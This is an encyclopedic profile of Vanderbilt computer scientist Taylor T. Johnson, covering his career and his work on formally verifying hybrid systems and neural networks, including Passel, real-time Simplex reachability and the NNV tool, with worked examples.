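# Taylor T. Johnson: career and work on verifying hybrid systems and neural networks

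## Education, posts and present role

Taylor T. Johnson is a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows, not only in tested cases. Most of the systems he studies are cyber-physical, meaning that software controls a physical machine or process, such as an aircraft, a car or a power grid. Since about 2018 many of them have also contained neural networks, and he is now best known for that part of his work. His laboratory, VeriVITAL (the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory), develops NNV, an open-source tool for checking neural networks. He also co-founded VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP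 2026)* (2026) describes the latest round.

In a curriculum vitae dated 21 October 2025, Johnson reports more than 140 papers, 6,081 citations and an h-index of 42 (42 of the papers have at least 42 citations each).

### Rice, Schlumberger and Illinois

Johnson trained as an electrical engineer and received his bachelor's degree from Rice University in 2008. From 2005 he spent his summers as an intern at Schlumberger, an oilfield services company that makes "downhole" tools, which work inside a well. The first job he lists there was building an internal web application that stored and reported measurements of the source code in embedded systems. In 2006 he wrote start-up software for a microcontroller, and in 2007 he added motor-control functions to reprogrammable chips. In 2008, at Clamart in France, he checked circuit designs by hand and by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a design many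 times with randomly varied values. He returned in 2010 as a graduate student and designed an estimator that calculates in real time how much power a turbine can supply, so that the pump it drives does not stall it. That summer's work led to a patent and to his first best-paper award, at a power engineering conference in 2011.

Johnson moved to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in August 2008. Sayan Mitra advised his master's thesis (2010), two case studies of fault-tolerant distributed machines, and his doctorate (2013), on safety proofs for networks of machines. Johnson also spent three summers with the Air Force Research Laboratory. In the first, in 2011, he and Mitra worked with R. Scott Erwin at the laboratory's Space Vehicles Directorate in Albuquerque on how to verify that a satellite avoids a collision as it manoeuvres towards a rendezvous.

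### Arlington and Vanderbilt

Johnson's first faculty post was as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Texas at Arlington, from September 2013 to August 2016. He spent the summers of 2014 and 2015 at another branch of the Air Force laboratory, the Information Directorate in Rome, New York, working with Steven Drager and Stanley Bak. He credits those summers with five papers and two software tools, including HyST, which translates models between verification programs. Bak co-authored much of Johnson's later work, including the first NNV paper. In 2015, Johnson also taught an online course in formal methods for the University of Connecticut to 26 United Technologies engineers on three continents.

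Vanderbilt hired him as an assistant professor in August 2016 and promoted him to associate professor in August 2021. His graduate course there, Automated Verification, had nine students in spring 2017 and 32 in spring 2025, though enrollment was low in some years between. In 2020 he added a research seminar on verifying machine learning.

Administrative work has taken up a growing share of Johnson's job. He has directed a master's programme in cyber-physical systems since 2021 and graduate studies in computer science since 2023, and he was associate chair of the department from 2024 to 2025. The department then moved to the new College of Connected Computing. It was to be among the first units to join, on 1 July 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt names technology visionary Matthew Johnson-Roberson as its first dean* (2025). Johnson became the college's Associate Dean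 for Graduate Education that year, before it had graduate students of its own. The first graduate intake was due in autumn 2026 and the first undergraduate intake in 2027, according to Vanderbilt University's *Decoding Vanderbilt's new College of Connected Computing* (2025).

He still held the deanship in June 2026, when Vanderbilt University's *College of Connected Computing Leadership* listed him as one of five associate deans. He was an associate professor in October 2025, and a profile by his research institute, ICONS, gave the same rank in August 2026. But that profile also still called him associate chair, as does his own homepage, so it is weak evidence that his rank had not changed. Johnson is a senior research scientist at the institute, which changed its name from the Institute for Software Integrated Systems to the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems in September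 2026, as Vanderbilt University's *Institute For Software Integrated Systems* reported.

In October 2025, Johnson listed current posts at two companies he had founded. He founded Verivital, LLC in December 2017 and is its chief technology officer. It develops, commercialises and consults on verification results that, by Johnson's description, arise from his research group, so he has a commercial interest in the methods his laboratory publishes. He founded CelerFama, Inc. in May 2017 and is its president. It works on automating data entry for electronic health records, which has no obvious bearing on the verification research.

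### What a proof about a machine involves

Suppose a car must keep its distance from the car in front on a motorway. The car in front holds a steady speed, and the car behind starts more than 40 metres back and closes on it at 10 to 12 metres per second. When its sensor detects a gap below 40 metres, the car behind brakes, slowing by 4 to 6 metres per second each second until the two speeds match, and then holds its speed. The sensor takes a reading every half second, so braking can start up to half a second late.

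Verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of the requirement to prove. Nobody can prove or refute "keeps a safe distance" until "safe" has a number, as in "the gap never falls below 15 metres".

The second is a model of the car, which has three modes (approaching, braking and following). In each mode, an equation governs how the gap and the closing speed change. A model that switches between discrete modes while continuous quantities evolve within each one is a hybrid automaton. A thermostat is a smaller example, with two modes (heater on and heater off) and one continuous quantity, the temperature.

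An engineer could test the car a thousand times, with a different closing speed and braking strength each time, and see it pass every test. But the gap is smallest only when the fastest approach, the weakest braking and the most delayed sensor reading coincide, and a thousand drives may never combine them. One failed test would show that the requirement does not hold, but no number of passed tests can show that it always does.

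A proof has to cover all the combinations at once. At 12 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 6 metres during the half-second delay. Braking from a closing speed *w* at a rate *a* takes another *w*²/2*a* metres, which in the worst case is 144/8, or 18. The gap therefore never falls below 40 − 6 − 18 = 16 metres, one metre more than the specification requires. This calculation gives the edge of what the field calls the reachable set, which is all the states (mode, gap and closing speed) that the car can get into from the permitted starting states. The system is safe if no state in that set breaks the specification. For a neural network, the reachable set is all the outputs the network can produce for a given range of inputs.

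Most machines have no such formula, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. A crude way to get one for the car is to divide the braking into short time steps and assume that, throughout each step, the car keeps closing at the speed it had when the step began. Since braking only reduces that speed, the method never underestimates the distance lost, but it can overestimate it by an amount that depends on the length of the step.

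| Length of time step | Steps needed | Distance lost while braking, at most | Gap the method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 | 24 m | 10 m |
| 1/2 second | 6 | 21 m | 13 m |
| 1/4 second | 12 | 19.5 m | 14.5 m |
| 1/8 second | 24 | 18.75 m | 15.25 m |

The 15-metre requirement is true, but the method cannot confirm it with steps of a quarter of a second or longer. Steps of an eighth of a second are short enough to confirm it, but they require more computation. Much of the technical work in this field, including Johnson's, aims to make the sets fit more tightly or to compute tight sets in less time.

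The stepping method is sound, so it never declares an unsafe system safe, because every gap it guarantees is smaller than the true minimum of 16 metres. It is not complete, since a complete method would decide every case it is meant for, given enough time. This one cannot confirm that the gap stays at or above exactly 16 metres, even though it does, because the guaranteed gap approaches 16 as the steps shrink but never reaches it. The method also cannot show that a requirement is false. If the requirement were 20 metres, the guarantee would fall short, but the approximation alone could cause that, so only an actual run of the model with a gap below 20 metres would prove the requirement false. No algorithm can decide every reachability question for hybrid automata in general, so researchers either accept some undecided cases or restrict the kinds of automaton they consider.

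The proof applies to the model, and it would still be correct if a real car braked more weakly than the model assumes. On a wet road that cut the braking rate to 2 metres per second every second, the worst case would use up 36 metres instead of 18, and the cars would collide.

### Awards for papers and software

Johnson won his most competitive award while he was still a student. In June 2012 he and Mitra received the best-paper prize for *A small model theorem for rectangular hybrid automata networks*, which Johnson records as first among 155 submissions to three conferences held together in Stockholm (the paper was at FORTE/FMOODS). In a "rectangular" automaton, each continuous quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits, much as the braking rate above lies between 4 and 6. With a small model theorem, checking groups up to some limited size is enough to settle the question for groups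 of any size, so checking a handful of cars in a convoy would give a proof for hundreds.

Two later paper awards went to work Johnson did with students at Vanderbilt, both on controllers rather than the theory of automata. In 2023, a study with Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap and Kerianne Hobbs won a distinguished paper award at SMC-IT, a conference on computing for space missions. It examined reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and run time assurance, a safeguard that steps in when the program chooses an unsafe action. The study tested how using the safeguard during training affects what the program learns and how well it then performs. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*, written with Serena Serbinowska, Preston Robinette and Gabor Karsai, won the 2024 best paper award at FMAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems. A behaviour tree is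 a branching plan that tells a robot which action to try next. The paper gives an exact mathematical definition of trees that also keep a memory, which is needed to prove anything about them. Both venues were small. SMC-IT accepted 15 of 25 papers in 2023, and FMAS accepted 14 of 19 in 2024.

The other three awards are for software. Many conferences in this area ask authors to submit their programs and data with the paper so that evaluators can rerun the experiments and check the results. These awards recognize repeatable, well-packaged work rather than the best paper at the conference. Those qualities matter a good deal when other people must trust the tool.

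The first, at the hybrid systems conference HSCC in 2016, was for a paper with Bak, Sergiy Bogomolov, Thomas Henzinger and Pradyot Prakash on "hybridization". When a machine's equations are too hard to analyse directly, this technique divides the range of possible states into parts and uses a simpler equation in each, with an allowance for the error so that the result stays sound. The second, at the FORMATS conference in 2022, went to *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, whose lead author was Johnson's student Xiaodong Yang. The method computes where a network's outputs violate the specification, then uses that information to change the network until they no longer do.

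The third software award came in May 2025 at ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems. Tianshu Bao, Johnson and three colleagues built neural networks that predict traffic on a road network while respecting the physics of traffic flow, and that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Unlike the work behind the other two awards, this work does not prove safety. Only two software awards appear in the short biography in Johnson's curriculum vitae, but all three are in its list of honours.

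## Proofs about hybrid systems at Illinois and Arlington

Johnson spent his doctorate on systems in which nobody knows the number of machines in advance, such as a robot swarm or a queue of aircraft waiting to land. In *Uniform verification of safety for parameterized networks of hybrid automata*, the dissertation he finished in 2013, he set out to prove safety for any number of participants. Each participant is a copy of the same hybrid automaton, and the copies interact. A network of each size has its own reachable set, so a proof that two cars keep a safe distance doesn't show that three will, and checking every size one by one would never end.

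His main test case was the landing protocol of the Small Aircraft Transportation System (SATS), a NASA concept for small airports without a control tower. Johnson and Mitra (2012) modelled each aircraft as a timed automaton, in which the continuous quantities are clocks, and checked the protocol with an existing tool, Model Checker Modulo Theories. The tool starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state that could lead into the set in one step, until it finds no new states. The final set contained none of the protocol's starting states, which proved that no two aircraft could collide, however many were in the queue.

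Because aircraft, unlike clocks, do not all move at exactly the same rate, Johnson also worked with rectangular automata, which allow a range of rates. These automata needed a different kind of proof.

### The small model theorem

Suppose the final approach to an airport is 10 miles long. Aircraft fly it at 90 to 120 miles per hour and must stay 3 miles apart. A new aircraft may start only when the one ahead has covered at least 4.75 miles. In the worst case, the leader flies its last 5.25 miles at the lowest speed, which takes three and a half minutes. In that time the follower covers 7 miles at the highest speed, leaving a gap of exactly 3 miles.

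One way to prove this for a queue of any length is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no single step can make false, where a step is either an aircraft changing mode or some time passing. "Every aircraft is at least 3 miles behind the one ahead" is always true under this protocol, but it is not inductive. A leader at mile 3 and a follower at mile 0 satisfy it, and a minute later they could be only 2.5 miles apart. The statement alone does not exclude that pair of positions, although the entry rule prevents it.

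A stronger statement does. If the leader has covered *l* miles and the follower *f*, it is:

*f* + (4/3)(10 − *l*) ≤ 7

The second term is the farthest the follower can fly before the leader finishes. The statement is true when the follower enters, because *f* is 0 and *l* is at least 4.75. It stays true because *f* grows by at most 2 miles a minute while the second term shrinks by at least 2. The statement also implies a gap of at least 3 miles until the leader lands.

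Nothing in that argument depends on how many other aircraft are queuing. Johnson and Mitra (2012), in *A Small Model Theorem for Rectangular Hybrid Automata Networks*, proved a general version for networks of identical rectangular automata. Each automaton may hold a fixed number of pointers to others and read their state through them, as an aircraft might read the position of the one ahead. The theorem concerns proposed invariants about all members of the network, or all pairs or larger groups of them. To establish that such a statement is inductive at every network size, it is enough to check the sizes up to

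(*e* + 1)(*k* + 2)

Here *k* is the number of members the condition refers to with "for all", and *e* is the number of pointer variables. With three such members and one pointer variable, the limit is 2 × 5, or 10.

The reason is that a failure in a large network would also appear in a small one. Imagine that a proposed invariant fails in a queue of 1,000 aircraft. There must then be a state in which the statement is true, and a single step after which some particular aircraft break it. Keep those aircraft, the one that moved and the ones they point to, and delete the rest. The statement was true of every pair among the 1,000, so it is true of every pair that remains. The step is still possible, since removing aircraft only removes constraints on it, and the same aircraft break the statement afterwards. The formula gives an upper limit on how many have to stay. (The 2 in it allows for the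 first and last members, which a condition may name directly.)

The theorem extends a result from small networks to networks of every size only when the result is that a statement is inductive, and someone has to come up with that statement first. Johnson notes in the dissertation that computing the reachable states for a fixed number of participants cannot, in general, prove safety for all numbers. For example, computing every reachable state for ten aircraft and finding no collision does not prove that eleven aircraft are safe.

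### What Passel proved

Johnson wrote a program, Passel, to find such statements automatically. It starts with a small network, say of three members, and uses an existing tool, PHAVer, to compute the reachable set. Passel then picks out what is true of one or two of the three members and replaces their numbers with "any member". The result is a guess about networks of every size. To test whether the guess is inductive, Passel uses Z3, a Microsoft program that decides logical formulas. If the small model theorem applies, finite networks are enough for the test. Otherwise Z3 has to handle the general formula and may fail.

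The project's web page lists eight test cases. Four are versions of Fischer's protocol, which uses timing to let programs take turns with a shared resource. A program writes its name in a shared slot, waits long enough for any other program to have written there too, and uses the resource only if its own name is still there.

| Test case | Safety proved for every size? | Time to generate invariants | Time to check them |
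|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, exact clocks | Yes | 8.5 s | 65 s |
| Fischer, exact clocks, with a bug | No | 19.6 s | 4,169 s |
| Fischer, varying clock rates | Yes | 9.7 s | 139 s |
| Fischer, varying clock rates, with a bug | No | 34.3 s | 6,578 s |
| Simple SATS | Yes | 4.5 s | 14.7 s |
| Sided SATS | Yes | 14.0 s | 81.1 s |
| TMux (mutual exclusion) | Yes | 3.2 s | 20.0 s |
| MUX-SEM (mutual exclusion) | Yes | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |

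Both failures are correct results, since those two protocols are faulty, but the checks took more than an hour for each. A failure does not prove that a protocol has a bug, because Passel also fails to verify a correct protocol if the invariants it guesses are too weak. The list contains no correct protocol that Passel failed to verify and no run that timed out, so it gives little idea of how often either would happen on new problems. The SATS models are also simplified and cover only the core of the landing protocol.

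Johnson described the work as the first fully automatic proof of this kind for networks with rectangular dynamics. From version 4.3.0, the Z3 solver returned "unknown" for some questions it had previously settled, and the software's web page advised users to stay on Z3 version 4.1. The software's last release was in April 2014. CPS-VO's *Passel*, an entry in an online catalogue of research tools, lists the project as inactive, with a successor planned inside HyST.

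All these proofs assume that every participant follows the same template and keeps within the stated rates. They also assume that participants can read each other's true state instantly, with no lost or late messages, which is a strong assumption for aircraft. If the leader in the example reported its position as one mile ahead of where it was, the follower would enter too early and the gap could shrink to about 1.7 miles.

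### Counting members instead of naming them

The weak point in Passel's procedure was the reachability step. In a later comparison, PHAVer ran out of memory on every example once the network had 11 members, and on some well before that. By 2014 Johnson had moved to Arlington. That year, in *Anonymized Reachability of Hybrid Automata Networks*, he and Mitra made this step less demanding by exploiting the fact that the network's members are identical.

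An ordinary tool stores "aircraft 1 is landing while 2 and 3 wait" separately from "aircraft 2 is landing while 1 and 3 wait". If the aircraft are interchangeable, the single record "one is landing while two wait" is enough. Passel's new method stores each set of states as a list of classes, with a formula describing the members of each class and a count of them. Thirty automata with three modes each have about 206 trillion possible combinations of modes if each automaton has a name, but only 496 if just the counts matter. The formulas also have to describe the clocks, so how much the method saves depends on the protocol.

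When one member changes mode, the algorithm removes it from its class, lowers that class's count by one and creates a new class for it. If two classes end up with equivalent formulas, the algorithm merges them and adds their counts. When time passes, every continuous variable in the network changes at once, so the algorithm updates all the formulas together and leaves the counts unchanged. Researchers had long used symmetry to shrink finite-state models and models with exact clocks, but as far as Johnson and Mitra knew, nobody had done so for models with quantities that change at uncertain rates.

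The clearest gain was on a mutual exclusion protocol with imprecise clocks. With seven members, PHAVer needed more than three hours and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, while Passel needed about three seconds and 70 megabytes. Passel still took only a few seconds with thirty members, and Johnson and Mitra ran the same protocol with hundreds and even thousands. The protocol suited the method unusually well because a single class formula needs to refer to only one representative member, however large the network is. The other examples reached tens of members, and memory use may still grow exponentially for very asymmetric protocols.

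The method is sound but computes an over-approximation. For example, it allows a step if some member might meet its condition, and it records only whether two pointers are equal or different. It also handles one fixed network size at a time, so a proof for all sizes still requires an inductive invariant.

### Deciding at run time when to take over

Proofs like those in the dissertation are done before a machine is switched on, but some controllers are too complicated to verify that way. Johnson, Bak, Marco Caccamo and Lui Sha developed a method that does part of the proof while the machine is running. They published it in a conference paper (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) and then in a longer journal article, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), with Johnson as lead author.

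Bak, Johnson and colleagues started from the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module chooses between an unverified high-performance controller and a simpler, verified safety controller. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2014), a talk on the method, they point out that making such a system safe is easy, since one could leave the safety controller in charge all the time. The difficulty is to use the high-performance controller as much as possible and still switch in time to keep the system safe.

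One earlier approach was to simulate the safety controller from a grid of starting states and record where it recovers. The computing time grows very quickly with the number of variables in the state. For a system with 11 variables, dividing each into 100 parts gives 10²² starting points, which would take 317 million years to simulate at a microsecond each. A year of computing would allow only about 17 parts per variable. However fine the grid, a real state can also fall between two grid points.

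Another approach used algebra and applied to machines described by a linear equation *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the machine's state and *u* is the command it receives. Solving a linear matrix inequality produces two matrices, *K* and *P*. As long as *x*ᵀ*Px* is below 1, a safety controller that applies *u* = *Kx* makes that quantity fall and breaks no constraint. The states where *x*ᵀ*Px* is below 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and the safety controller can keep the system inside it indefinitely. The decision module therefore switches to the safety controller before the system could leave the ellipsoid.

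The guarantee holds, but it leaves out many recoverable states. The calculation excludes states in which the controller would push the motor to its limit, even if the machine could recover from them. The region's shape excludes more, because a ball fills most of the box around it in two dimensions but only about a quarter of one per cent in ten. The rule also needs a buffer at the edge, because it allows for the worst command the unverified controller could send rather than using the actual command.

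Bak and his colleagues let the system leave the ellipsoid if it can provably return. Whenever the unverified controller issues a command, the decision module predicts where that command will take the system by the next check. It then computes the reachable set from there under the safety controller. The command goes through if that set satisfies every constraint and ends up entirely inside the ellipsoid. Otherwise the safety controller takes over immediately. Recovery is still possible because the previous check covered the present state. The calculation only has to cover a short time, since it can stop once the set is back inside the ellipsoid, where the older guarantee applies.

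Existing reachability tools were not meant to run inside a control loop, so the group built an algorithm that could, using a technique called face lifting. It encloses the possible states in a box and calculates how far each face could move in a short time. For example, suppose a pendulum's tilt is between 1 and 2 degrees and grows at a rate per second equal to its current value. At the upper face, the tilt grows at 2 degrees per second, so the face should move about 0.2 degrees in a tenth of a second. But the growth speeds up across that 0.2-degree strip, reaching 2.2 degrees per second at the far side. The algorithm therefore assumes the faster rate for the whole strip, which means that no state can cross it in less than 0.2/2.2, or about 0.091, seconds. It moves the face to 2.2 degrees and advances the clock by that amount. The true upper limit at that moment is about 2.19 degrees, so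 the box slightly over-approximates the possible states, as intended.

The algorithm treats the other faces the same way and uses the smallest of their times as the length of the step. If the speed in a strip is much higher than first estimated, the algorithm builds a wider strip and tries again. Each step therefore covers at least half the requested time, which limits the number of steps. After one complete pass, the algorithm halves the step length and repeats the calculation more precisely until the deadline. Boxes fit a turning or slanting set badly, and the excess builds up over many steps. Bak and his colleagues accepted this in exchange for speed because they needed only short predictions.

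They tested the rule on an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, with four state variables and a limited control input. The region in which the unverified controller could stay in control was 227 per cent larger than under the ellipsoid rule. Bak and colleagues estimated from simulations that the largest possible gain was 247 per cent, so the new rule came close to the best any rule could do on this system. They measured the gain on only this four-dimensional system, so the result does not show how much the rule would help in systems with more dimensions. The journal version also includes runs on ARM and AVR processors, which are common in embedded devices.

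In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) criticized the deadline handling. They argued that such methods become more precise with more running time, but many safety-critical systems need a known upper limit on how long each task takes. They rewrote the loop so that a single factor fixes its precision and running time in advance. The smallest guaranteed limit on their test processor was about 33 milliseconds. The original rule can remain safe without such a limit if an unfinished calculation counts as a failed check, but on a slow processor the system then switches to the safety controller more often than necessary.

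The guarantee also depends on conditions that the decision module does not check. An engineer has to supply a function that bounds how fast each quantity can change anywhere in a given box, and if those bounds are wrong, so is the reachable set. The error in the measured state has to stay within what the calculation allows for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects a machine only against faults in the unverified controller. The proof does not cover faults in the safety controller or in the computer that runs both controllers.

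Johnson's group later applied the method to a small self-driving car at Vanderbilt. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a rule under which the safety controller takes over if the car's reachable set touches an obstacle or another car's reachable set.

### Translating models and finding hidden assumptions

Two smaller projects from the Arlington years dealt with the models themselves. Verification programs for hybrid systems mostly use the same definition of a hybrid automaton, but each has its own file format. Bak, Sergiy Bogomolov and Johnson released HyST in 2015 to translate between them. For example, a researcher who has described a thermostat for the tool SpaceEx can use HyST to produce a version for another tool, Flow*, and compare the results. HyST can also alter a model during translation to make it easier to analyse. A proof about the translated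 model applies to the original only if the translation preserved every behaviour that matters.

The other project was meant to find assumptions that nobody had written down. Engineers often replace a part or update the software in a machine years after designing it, and the new component may not meet a condition that the rest of the system depends on. Johnson, Bak and Steven Drager called this a specification mismatch. Their prototype, Hynger (2015), records runs of a simulated system and passes them to Daikon, an existing program that looks for statements true in every recorded run. Their main example was a converter that changes one direct-current voltage into another. A change to the physical circuit broke a tolerance that the control software relied on, and Hynger detected the mismatch. The statements it finds are only candidates, because they come from a limited number of runs. An engineer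 still has to prove them or decide that they should be part of the specification.

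## Verifying neural networks with NNV

For verification, a trained neural network is a long, fixed formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into zero. Johnson could therefore ask of a network, as of a hybrid system, whether any input in a given range can lead to an output that breaks the specification.

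His group's first method was based on hybrid-systems tools such as C2E2 and HyLAA, which build proofs from a limited number of simulations. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) divided the input range into small boxes and ran the network on the centre of each one. They then calculated, layer by layer, the most the output could change for any other input in that box. Adding this margin around each simulated output gives an over-approximation of the reachable set.

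They tried this on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from the angles of its two joints. The network's training data covered only the arm's normal working angles, but its predictions had to stay within fixed limits over a wider range. With boxes that extended 0.05 radians either side of the centre, the method was inconclusive, although 5,000 random inputs produced no violation. With boxes that extended 0.02 radians, it proved that the predictions stayed within the limits. Using small boxes soon takes too much computation, because the number of boxes, like the number of points in a simulation grid, grows very quickly with the number of inputs the network takes.

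For ReLU networks, the set of possible outputs can be computed exactly. Johnson's group showed in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2018) that if the inputs fill a polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a cube), the outputs fill a collection of polytopes. Even a small network can produce many of them. In *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, Johnson (2024) gave an example with 49 hidden neurons and 1,250 polytopes. Every layer stretches and turns these shapes, which is slow to calculate with the usual ways of describing a polytope.

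### Star sets

In 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, described the same shapes in a cheaper form, which Bak and a colleague had already used for large linear systems. A star set contains every point *x* that satisfies

*x* = *c* + Σ *αᵢvᵢ*, with *Pα* ≤ *q*

Here *c* is the centre, the vectors *vᵢ* are directions, and each number *αᵢ* is how far to move along its direction. The matrix *P* and the vector *q* set linear limits on those numbers, such as −1 ≤ *α*₁ ≤ 1.

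A network layer first turns its input *x* into *Wx* + *b*, where *W* contains the weights and *b* the constants. For a star, this affine step replaces *c* with *Wc* + *b* and each *vᵢ* with *Wvᵢ*, but leaves the limits on *α* unchanged.

The layer then applies ReLU to each neuron. If a neuron's value is positive throughout the star, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it is negative throughout, ReLU sets it to zero. If the value can have either sign, the exact method splits the star in two where the value is zero. It leaves the positive part unchanged and sets that neuron's value to zero in the negative part. Both parts are stars, each with one extra constraint. Since each split can double the number of stars, a network with *N* neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ stars.

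The relaxed method keeps a single star. Suppose a neuron's value *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. Instead of cutting, the method adds a new variable *y* for the neuron's output and gives it three limits:

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

On a graph, these limits enclose a triangle around the bent line of ReLU. The true output always lies in the triangle, so the method is sound, but the triangle also contains outputs the neuron cannot produce.

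A small example is a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and output ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The requirement is that the output never exceeds 2.5. The input star has centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients *α*₁ and *α*₂ between −1 and 1. The weights change the directions to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron's value then ranges from −2 to 2, so the exact method has to cut for both neurons and ends up with four stars.

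| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, which proves the requirement.

In the relaxed method, *l* is −2 and *u* is 2, so the third limit becomes *y* ≤ *z*/2 + 1. Adding the limits for the two neurons gives

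output ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The relaxed star contains an output of 3 at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, where the network gives 2. Because 3 is more than 2.5, the answer is "unknown". The star still gives a tighter bound than a method that treats the neurons separately. Such a method would let both neurons reach 2 at once and allow an output of 4, whereas in the star both values depend on the same *α*₁ and *α*₂.

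Tran and colleagues tested both methods on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks trained to replace a large lookup table in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. With 300 hidden neurons per network, the exact method could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ stars, but on one network it produced only 421. Tran and colleagues then set a requirement that this network violated. Sixty of the stars reached the forbidden outputs, and the researchers used them to work out every input that causes a violation, which, as far as they knew, no other method could do.

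The exact method was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, an earlier exact tool, but it ran on 90 processor cores and Reluplex did not use parallel computing. In one case that was also run on a single core, the exact method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. The relaxed method ran 118 times as fast as Reluplex on only one core, but it left some cases undecided.

### NNV in 2020 and 2023

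The prototype from those tests became NNV, the MATLAB software that Tran, Yang and colleagues presented in *NNV* (2020). When the relaxed method cannot prove a requirement, NNV tries random inputs from the range. It returns "unsafe" if one breaks the requirement and "unknown" otherwise.

Property 3, one of the standard requirements for ACAS Xu, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. NNV's exact method proved this for 42 of the 45 networks and found violations in the other three, taking 1,371 seconds in total. Its relaxed method took 52 seconds, but proved the property for 29 networks and left 16 undecided. ReluVal, a rival tool, settled all 45 faster than the exact method, in 416 seconds.

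NNV also handles networks that control a machine. It computes the set of commands the network could give, then the set of states those commands could lead to, and repeats this for each control step. In a star, the commands and states depend on the same *α*, so the calculation pairs each command only with states that could have produced it. Tran, Cai and colleagues had used star sets in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019) to find all the starting conditions from which a learned emergency braking system is safe. A method based on polyhedra could not prove the system safe.

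The example in the 2020 paper was adaptive cruise control. A car travels at about 30 metres per second, roughly 60 metres behind another car that suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the rear car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. Using a simple linear model of the two cars, NNV proved that the rear car would keep this gap when the front car started at 27 metres per second or more, and found violations when the front car started at 24 to 27. When Tran and colleagues added a small friction term to the model, the system was unsafe at every speed they tried. They had trained the controller on the simpler model, and they warned that controllers trained in simulation may fail in real systems because a simulation never matches the machine exactly.

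Version 2.0, in 2023, added support for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and neural differential equations, in which a network determines how a quantity changes over time. It also added support for networks that label every pixel of an image. Johnson's group applied pixel labelling to an underwater vehicle that finds pipes by sonar. In his February 2024 talk, Johnson reported a proof that no disturbance of a certain size could fool the network on the test images. He did not give the size and said he had to be "a little vague", so outsiders cannot judge how strong the result is.

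### NNV3

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2026) describes the current version, which uses the star set as a template. For video, the centre is a whole clip and each direction is one way the clip could vary. For networks that work on graphs, such as models of a power grid, the star also includes the connections between the points. For changes to the network itself, the directions come from the weights rather than the inputs. All of these share most of their code, so supporting a new kind of data mainly means defining a new kind of star and adding rules for its layers.

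Tumlin and colleagues returned to ACAS Xu property 3 with 20 test cases and a limit of 900 seconds for each.

| NNV3 method | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.2 s |
| Relaxed | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 s |
| Faster, looser relaxation | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.3 s |

The relaxed method proved more cases than the exact one, which ran out of time on nine. Those timeouts are odd, because in 2020 the exact method took less than 400 seconds on each of the 45 networks. The settings may have differed, but Tumlin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also ran MathWorks' commercial verification library, which proved none of the 20 cases, though it offers only its least precise method for this kind of requirement. Both tools proved every case on an image robustness test that suited them both.

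A network's weights can change slightly when engineers store them with fewer digits to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues let the weights in one layer of a digit-recognition network vary by 0.2 per cent of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. NNV3 proved that the label would stay correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It could not determine whether the label would stay correct for the remaining images. Allowing changes in several layers at once, or in a very wide layer, makes the calculation much slower.

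The video test used only ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved that small changes in brightness could not alter the label for seven of them, and the other three were undecided. The group also tested fairness, another new kind of requirement, on two small networks trained on census data. NNV3 proved that changing only a sensitive attribute would not change the prediction for 89 per cent of people in one network and 87 per cent in the other. When the other details could also vary by the largest amount tested, those shares fell to 22 and 27 per cent.

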